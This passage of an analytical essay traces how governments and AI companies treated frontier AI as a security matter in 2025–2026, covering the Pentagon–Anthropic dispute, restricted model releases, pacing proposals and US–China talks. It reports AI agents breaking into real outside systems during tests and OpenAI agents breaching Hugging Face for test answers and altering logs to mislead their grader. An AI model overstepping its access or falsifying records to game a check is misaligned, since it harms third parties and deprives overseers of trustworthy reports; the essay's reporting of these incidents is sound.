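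The signatories were also more varied. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Trump; Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The number of signatures rose from several hundred to more than 100,000. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one.

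Mullen and Rice gave the appeal some standing with national security professionals, but both had left office, and no government took up the ban. The statement also didn't say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how Washington could tell whether a laboratory in China was complying with the ban.

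## Washington treats powerful AI models as security assets, 2026

In January 2025 the Trump administration cancelled Biden's reporting rules because they burdened AI companies. In the first half of 2026 it barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from government work, objected when the company wanted to share a powerful model more widely, and then ordered it to cut off every foreign user. Anthropic's newest models could find and exploit software flaws, and officials began to treat them as something the nation had to control.

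### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce them.

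In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei in person and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

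Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, saying the company was putting troops in danger. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. One, from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The other, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Emil Michael, an under secretary, described the threat in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and had become increasingly hostile in the press. Two days after the memo's date, he was still sending Amodei contract language and telling him they were "very close".

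Anthropic sued in two courts. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, 2026) lists its supporters, who included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

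The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on 25 September under the 2018 law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motives, was "manipulating" the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced terms it disliked. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider boycott is blocked.

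It was extraordinary to use a supply chain law against an American company over a contract dispute. Hegseth described the danger as Anthropic wanting a veto over military operations, rather than as AI itself. When a supplier's contract included a limit much like the one AI researchers had sought in 2015, the government treated it as a threat to the nation.

At a hearing in May, appeals court judges also took AI's unpredictability as a reason to let the military choose its supplier, which supported the Pentagon's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box". Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude away from autonomous weapons.

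### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave access to about 50 organizations that run or protect important systems, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. No law required Anthropic to restrict access. But a small group in a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026).

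Later that month Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, officials were concerned about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use. The second concern treats the model as a scarce resource that the government wants for itself, rather than as a dangerous tool to keep from criminals.

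Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos in April, while the Pentagon's lawyers were defending the claim that its maker was a security risk. She found the two hard to reconcile.

The objection was informal, with no accompanying order, and does not seem to have lasted long. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that by June about 200 institutions in 15 countries had been able to use the preview to look for weaknesses. In October Anthropic (2026) opened a later Mythos model to security professionals who qualified for access.

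### The June order on foreign access

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary arrangement for companies to work with the government before releasing powerful models. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its latest Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

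At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to comply.

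In a letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick expressed fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. A warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, prompted him to act. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that rival models could find the same minor weaknesses. Other reports said officials feared that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. According to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), that account rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

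Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power his department had never used, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. But Fable stayed on computers that Anthropic used, and customers sent it questions over the internet. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the department had said in three published opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

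More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to relent, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether other companies' models could do the same things. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the move "baffling", because the administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China while denying these models to close allies. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, adds another inconsistency. The order made Anthropic disable its models for American allies a week after Trump had issued a memorandum requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

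Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control.

The order lasted two weeks in its original form. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but he kept the restriction on Fable. By November Anthropic was selling a newer Fable to the public. The government's influence over releases outlasted the order. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, as officials had requested. Three weeks later Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating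 which companies could use new models from both developers.

The summits of 2023 and 2024 had not settled who could stop an AI model or what evidence they would need. In June 2026, one official stopped two models in an afternoon without publishing any test results.

### Whom the restrictions protected

The limited release in April probably also protected people outside the United States, because businesses and governments everywhere run much the same software. When the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw that Mythos has found, a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Shanghai can install the fix as easily as one in Ohio.

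The June order is harder to defend on those grounds. In a post reproduced by LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, included "international partners and allies" among those the government was protecting. If Fable's safeguards were as weak as officials feared, people in other countries were safer while it was offline, but that was because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. If it could have, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access. Allied governments and companies that had been using Mythos to find their own weaknesses also had to stop, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that their cyber defences suffered. The first organizations to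 get Mythos 5 back were American.

The order also did not stop Anthropic from training stronger models. Lutnick's stated concern was who might use them, not what they might do without being asked. For those who fear that people will lose control of AI, a model is no safer when an approved American company uses it than when someone in Paris does.

### How allied governments reacted

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. French President Emmanuel Macron said the episode was a wake-up call about the dangers of AI but described the American reaction as "strictly nationalist". He warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. The European Commission said that security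 measures should not discriminate against partners. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models but released few details.

Most of these allies were asking for access, but they had also begun to plan for doing without it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the lesson was to build and diversify. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from Mistral, a Paris company. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wanted France to master AI as part of its sovereignty, as it had mastered nuclear power.

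European researchers doubted this would be easy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, one researcher calls for a joint European effort like the one that created Airbus. Another thinks Europe cannot build models to match Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by trade threats.

The United States restricted a model to make itself safer, and its allies concluded that they needed powerful models of their own. This resembles a security dilemma, though that term usually describes rivals. If the allies build such models, more governments will have to agree before anyone can limit them worldwide.

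### AI agents that entered real systems

From late July, companies disclosed cases in which AI models themselves had broken into computer systems. Anthropic described four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In a September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

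Officials mostly treated such incidents as failures by companies. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In Washington, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported in October. These tools of normal politics are suited to cases where a company has been careless, but less so if the next model is harder to contain, a possibility that some AI company employees raised publicly that September.

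The break-ins by models led to subpoenas, whereas in June Lutnick had withdrawn two models worldwide over a flaw that, by Anthropic's account, had harmed nobody. Some of the difference is because the break-ins were accidental and the reported damage was small, but the law probably explains more of it. Export controls gave Lutnick a quick way to act against foreign users, but the arrangement Trump had created on 2 June for checking new models before release was voluntary.

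## The September 2026 warnings from inside the AI companies and the political response

People inside the AI companies repeatedly cited one of the summer's break-ins. In July OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the company's AI agents began exchanging messages through a shared software repository. Without being asked to, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, in search of answers to the test. They then altered the records of their activity to mislead the program that graded them.

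At the end of that month, according to the Washington think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

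### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his announcement, in which he accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He believed Anthropic understood the stakes but felt it had to reach superintelligence first because it was sure nobody else would act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

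Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend (alignment), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He called the risk from existing models low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, but news outlets soon misreported it. A summary printed with The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes it to Anthropic. The Romanian news article *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026) attributes it to a former employee and changes the date to 2030. Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale (International Business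 Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). A week after resigning, he admitted he found it very hard to describe concretely how AI would kill everyone.

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, with no worse intentions but greater capabilities, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

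In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He had given the Senate a different reason that year, that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries, and he still believed it. But he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each leading company, with desks, badges and nearly the same access as its own risk staff, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improved their models. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that none of this meant halting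 model training.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that his company would also admit independent evaluators to its offices. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman's promise still went further than the one-sentence statement about extinction that he and Hassabis signed in 2023, which did not commit them to any action.

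### What Amodei wanted to protect

Amodei's essay was a much more complete securitizing move than the warnings of 2014. He had expert authority, described a danger less than a year away and proposed a list of measures. He also addressed an audience that could act, since he wanted Washington to regulate every leading American developer, including those unwilling to cooperate.

Most of the measures were a kind of risk management. He took the idea of resident evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The closest to an extraordinary measure was a waiver from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree on how fast they will improve their products. The danger he described in most detail was also milder than Coxon's, since a takeover of the internet would be a disaster but far less severe than human extinction.

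Anthropic's CEO warned that AI could endanger both humanity and the national security of the United States. He feared that it would threaten people everywhere, and in calling for developers to pace their work on frontier models, he wrote that "we owe it to humanity" to try, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He also agreed with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He expected Chinese developers to be less careful and thought that, even if they avoided accidents, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

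So he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allowed, and to make that lead as large as possible. He supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models. He argued that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He imagined agreements with China in four stages: a ban on AI help for biological weapons, safety tests before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and, least likely, a complete pause.

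Leopold Aschenbrenner had also wanted a long American lead so that developers would have time to be careful. He would have used that time near the end of the race, while Amodei wanted to start using it immediately.

Critics doubted that the two halves of the plan fit together. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control yet assumes that AI in China will obey the government. Bauschard also asks what the lead is in, since one country can have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. He warns that a very large American lead could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

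The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related objection using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how much both lose if AI escapes control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Depending on these values, both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will not. In the case the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

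The column places Amodei's essay in that last case, because he assumes that China will not stop and wants export controls to hold it back. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, and a chip shortage does not make it more afraid. Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. He could answer that chip controls buy time even if they persuade nobody. But if the model is roughly right, evidence from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face would do more than chip controls to bring China to an agreement.

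The speed limit would also be hard to verify. Amodei compares it to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles, but satellites that can count missiles cannot measure self-improvement. According to the column, the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where states could not reliably detect them from a distance.

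### The reply from Trump and Vance

Reporters asked President Trump about the essay on Sunday 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". According to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising fears of "things that won't happen".

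He was blunter the next day, telling Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in a phone call during a conference in Los Angeles that the talk of danger was "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* quotes the end of his post, "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!"

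Trump's reply framed AI as a national security issue in four words. In his framing, America's position was at stake, China was the threat, and the remedy was to keep going. By writing of traitors, he also hinted that the people giving the warnings were themselves a danger to the nation. He suggested that winning would help deal with the risks of AI. That is plausible for risks from a hostile government, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and they got out while the United States was in the lead.

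JD Vance mostly objected to who was asking for regulation. He told reporters that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". In a New York Post interview summarized by Arvinte, he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, and that he would oppose any rules that shielded AI companies from antitrust law and let them act as a cartel. He worried much more about the slow erosion of privacy and about growing inequality. (In February the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on the use of Claude, including a ban on mass surveillance of Americans.) Vance treated AI as a matter for normal politics, with familiar disputes over competition and civil liberties.

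That same week Vance told an AI conference in Los Angeles that companies building a Frankenstein's monster should stop, and give other businesses the tools to defend themselves, instead of asking the government for regulation. Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă”*, which relays a Guardian report, described this as a break with Trump because Vance was at least willing to consider that the danger might be real.

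David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, similarly told the companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and that they needed nobody's permission. That is a fair challenge to any single company, but an agreement among competitors may break antitrust law, and Vance had just promised to oppose an exemption.

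Republicans in Congress were more receptive. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders. He added that losing America's edge to China would itself be a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow AI development. Neither proposed a concrete measure. As president, Barack Obama had told his security team not to worry "yet" about machines taking over. He now advised Democrats to campaign on AI, with plans for safety, children and jobs.

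### Would a slower America fall behind?

Trump and Amodei both assumed that the United States would lose part of its lead if it slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it would lose less than most people think, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work and avoid using computing power on failed experiments. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it could not follow so closely.

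If American companies held finished models back for an extra six months of testing, their Chinese competitors would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would reduce their lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough and depend on China remaining short of chips. If they are about right, the US government could make American companies more careful without first reaching an agreement with China, and "whoever wins AI wins" would be a weak argument against doing so.

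### Doubts about the evidence and the motives

Huang told an audience in San Francisco on 15 September to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). His company sells the chips AI developers use, so he had at least as much money at stake as the people he disagreed with.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues more carefully against the danger. It points out that OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test from which the company had removed the safeguards, and that Amodei does not explain how he got from there to his forecast of a takeover of the internet within a year. That missing explanation is the weakest point in his case. The missing safeguards are less reassuring than they seem, though, because a company has to test its models without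 them to learn what the models can do, and these agents got out during such a test.

Il Foglio also suspects the companies of wanting rules that hurt their competitors. If Anthropic is the only company to admit evaluators, it bears the burden alone, but once the state requires them everywhere, smaller companies suffer most. The American Conservative adds that the proposed evaluators are not as independent as they sound. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

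In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

A company that sincerely thought a precaution was necessary would also want its competitors to take it, so the proposal alone cannot reveal the motive. A selfish motive would not make the danger less real, either. The suspicion fits Coxon less well than Amodei, since Coxon was leaving the industry and called his former employer irresponsible. Having the government choose and pay the evaluators would be a practical way to address the doubts about them.

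### Anthropic delays its next model

Amodei partly answered Sacks's challenge in a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's share sale. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to speed up its own research.

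Anthropic gave something up by delaying training and needed nobody's permission to do it, but the delay was short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that had called for a slowdown, expected the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Competitors would keep working, and Anthropic's researchers could use the time for other things.

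The legislation Amodei now proposed was stronger than anything in the summit agreements of 2023 and 2024. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes the proposal. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies, or organizations they licensed, would test it. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's training or release. The summits had not settled who could stop a project. Amodei also wanted the law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

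Coordination with China, the third step in September, had little place in the new essay. Amodei wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland disagrees. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last, so only an international agreement can provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

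### Voters and the bill to ban superintelligence

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, the polling centre AP-NORC reported in October, but this does not show that most of them fear extinction. The Associated Press found people in both parties worried about rising electricity bills and the farmland and water that data centres use, and those worries alone could lead someone to say that AI is moving too fast. The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement in 2025 is more direct evidence on that fear. It found that a majority opposed building superhuman AI before it was proven safe, though the institute was campaigning for that position.

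The public also expects less of AI than the people who build it do. In surveys that Anthropic published on 16 October, 91 percent of the staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. People who doubt that AI will soon make such discoveries have less reason to believe that it will soon be able to kill everyone.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. The magazine Reason objected in November that the list of precursors would make criminals of people who build today's AI. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December, Newsweek reported. In securitization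 theory's terms, the bill was the most complete American securitizing move so far, because elected legislators were demanding a prohibition and calling the situation an emergency.

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law soon. The current Congress ends in early January, and its unfinished bills expire with it. Democrats did well in November's midterm elections, but Trump could veto a new version, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Reason reports that Casar has already narrowed his priority for the next Congress to a ban on recursive self-improvement alone, which is close to the speed limit Amodei wants and might attract some of the companies.

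### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts to one another about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be useful, given that Australia waited about three months to hear that an OpenAI agent had breached its health data portal.

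France could get only six countries to sign a non-binding text, although its president, Emmanuel Macron, had called Washington's order against Anthropic's models a wake-up call about AI's dangers. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, which had both been among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration three years earlier.

António Guterres went further on 23 November and urged all countries to develop a global framework for managing the risks of AI within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He had welcomed the idea of an international monitoring body in 2023, but the deadline was new. The secretary-general can propose such a framework but cannot make any state join it, and the Trump administration had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected central control of AI by international bodies.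 Guterres's term ends on 31 December, which leaves his successor to pursue the deadline.

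## China's position and its 2026 talks with the United States

On 19 November 2026, four days before Guterres set his deadline, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen at their third meeting of the year. Their governments had agreed in May to hold talks on the subject and in September to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Talks between China and the United States matter more than a declaration signed by six other countries. Xi has also said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, which seems closer to Nick Bostrom's view than to Trump's.

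### How Chinese officials speak of danger

Mandarin has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A Chinese official who worries about AI *anquan* might be thinking of a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party or a machine that nobody can switch off. Translators have to pick one English word, which is partly why Western readers disagree about what the Chinese government fears.

The official idea of national security is just as broad. Xi introduced his "holistic" concept in April 2014 with eleven fields, including culture and ecology, and later official lists have about twenty, including AI. The foundation is political security, which means above all keeping the Party in power. The Copenhagen School assumed that an issue starts in normal politics and becomes a security issue when someone argues that it needs measures outside normal rules. Chinese officials put AI on the security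 list beside grain supplies and the deep sea without suspending normal rules for any of them, so the label alone is poor evidence of how worried they are.

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng applied the Copenhagen School's theory to China in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). He concluded that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. In his account, the Chinese government itself presents AI as a security issue because it wants mayors to pay for research parks and companies to invest, whereas in the West scientists had given the warnings and needed a government to listen.

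Beijing could draw on an old anxiety about technology, since Chinese schoolchildren learn that foreign powers with better weapons humiliated their country in the nineteenth century. Its national securitization of AI was meant to protect the Party's rule as well as the nation, and it fits the State Council's 2017 plan. Jinghan Zeng thought the resulting techno-nationalism could harm China's ambition to lead the field, presumably because foreign companies and researchers would become wary of working with China.

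Fear of AI itself became more prominent in official Chinese documents after ChatGPT's release. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a framework for AI safety, which warned that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to seize control from people. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top officials, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The framework is not binding, and Xi's measures are ordinary risk management. Still, the committee's warning about AI seizing control went further than anything in the action plan the Trump administration published that July.

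### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In it, China asks developers to make AI systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that they always remain under human control. It wants riskier systems to be tested more strictly, and it supports discussions at the United Nations about a new international body. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the announcement.

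In the same text, Beijing opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. The text does not name the United States, but the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls the day before it was released.

Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump released his. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Some of the plan's thirteen points concern safety standards and testing, but much of it is about spreading the technology through open-source models, computing centres and training for poorer countries. Trump's plan promoted exports of American AI, so the two governments were competing for some of the same customers.

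Li proposed an organization to help countries work together. It would be much weaker than the Atomic Development Authority planned in 1946, since he did not ask for it to inspect data centres or stop anyone from training a model.

### Fear of losing control, or a wish for chips?

A sceptic can point out that Chinese officials rarely mention the dangers of AI without complaining about export controls. China's ambassador did both in one speech to the Security Council in 2023. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed talks on AI risk and accused Washington of contradicting itself by restricting technology sales while urging cooperation.

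That month China also issued a joint statement with the Netherlands, the home of ASML, which makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. According to *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* in Elbalad News, the two governments supported international governance of military AI and agreed to keep talking about export controls.

China's votes give reason not to take its statements at face value. For example, it abstained in October's General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons, though a government whose leader insists on human control over AI might have been expected to vote yes.

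The best evidence that Chinese officials are really concerned about AI is what they tell each other. Xi gained nothing abroad by warning the Politburo about it, although the Party published a summary of his remarks. A standards committee that writes for Chinese engineers had no obvious diplomatic reason to describe machines seizing power. Prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, have also signed warnings about existential risk, and they probably would not have done so repeatedly if Beijing had objected.

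Xi's behaviour in November fits both readings. On the 16th, three days before he met Trump, Washington announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. If Beijing wanted the AI talks only as a way to get chips, the new limits gave it a good reason to call them off. Instead Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI risk, and in the official Chinese account he did not mention chips. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks Xi was friendly because he needs Trump to stop further controls.

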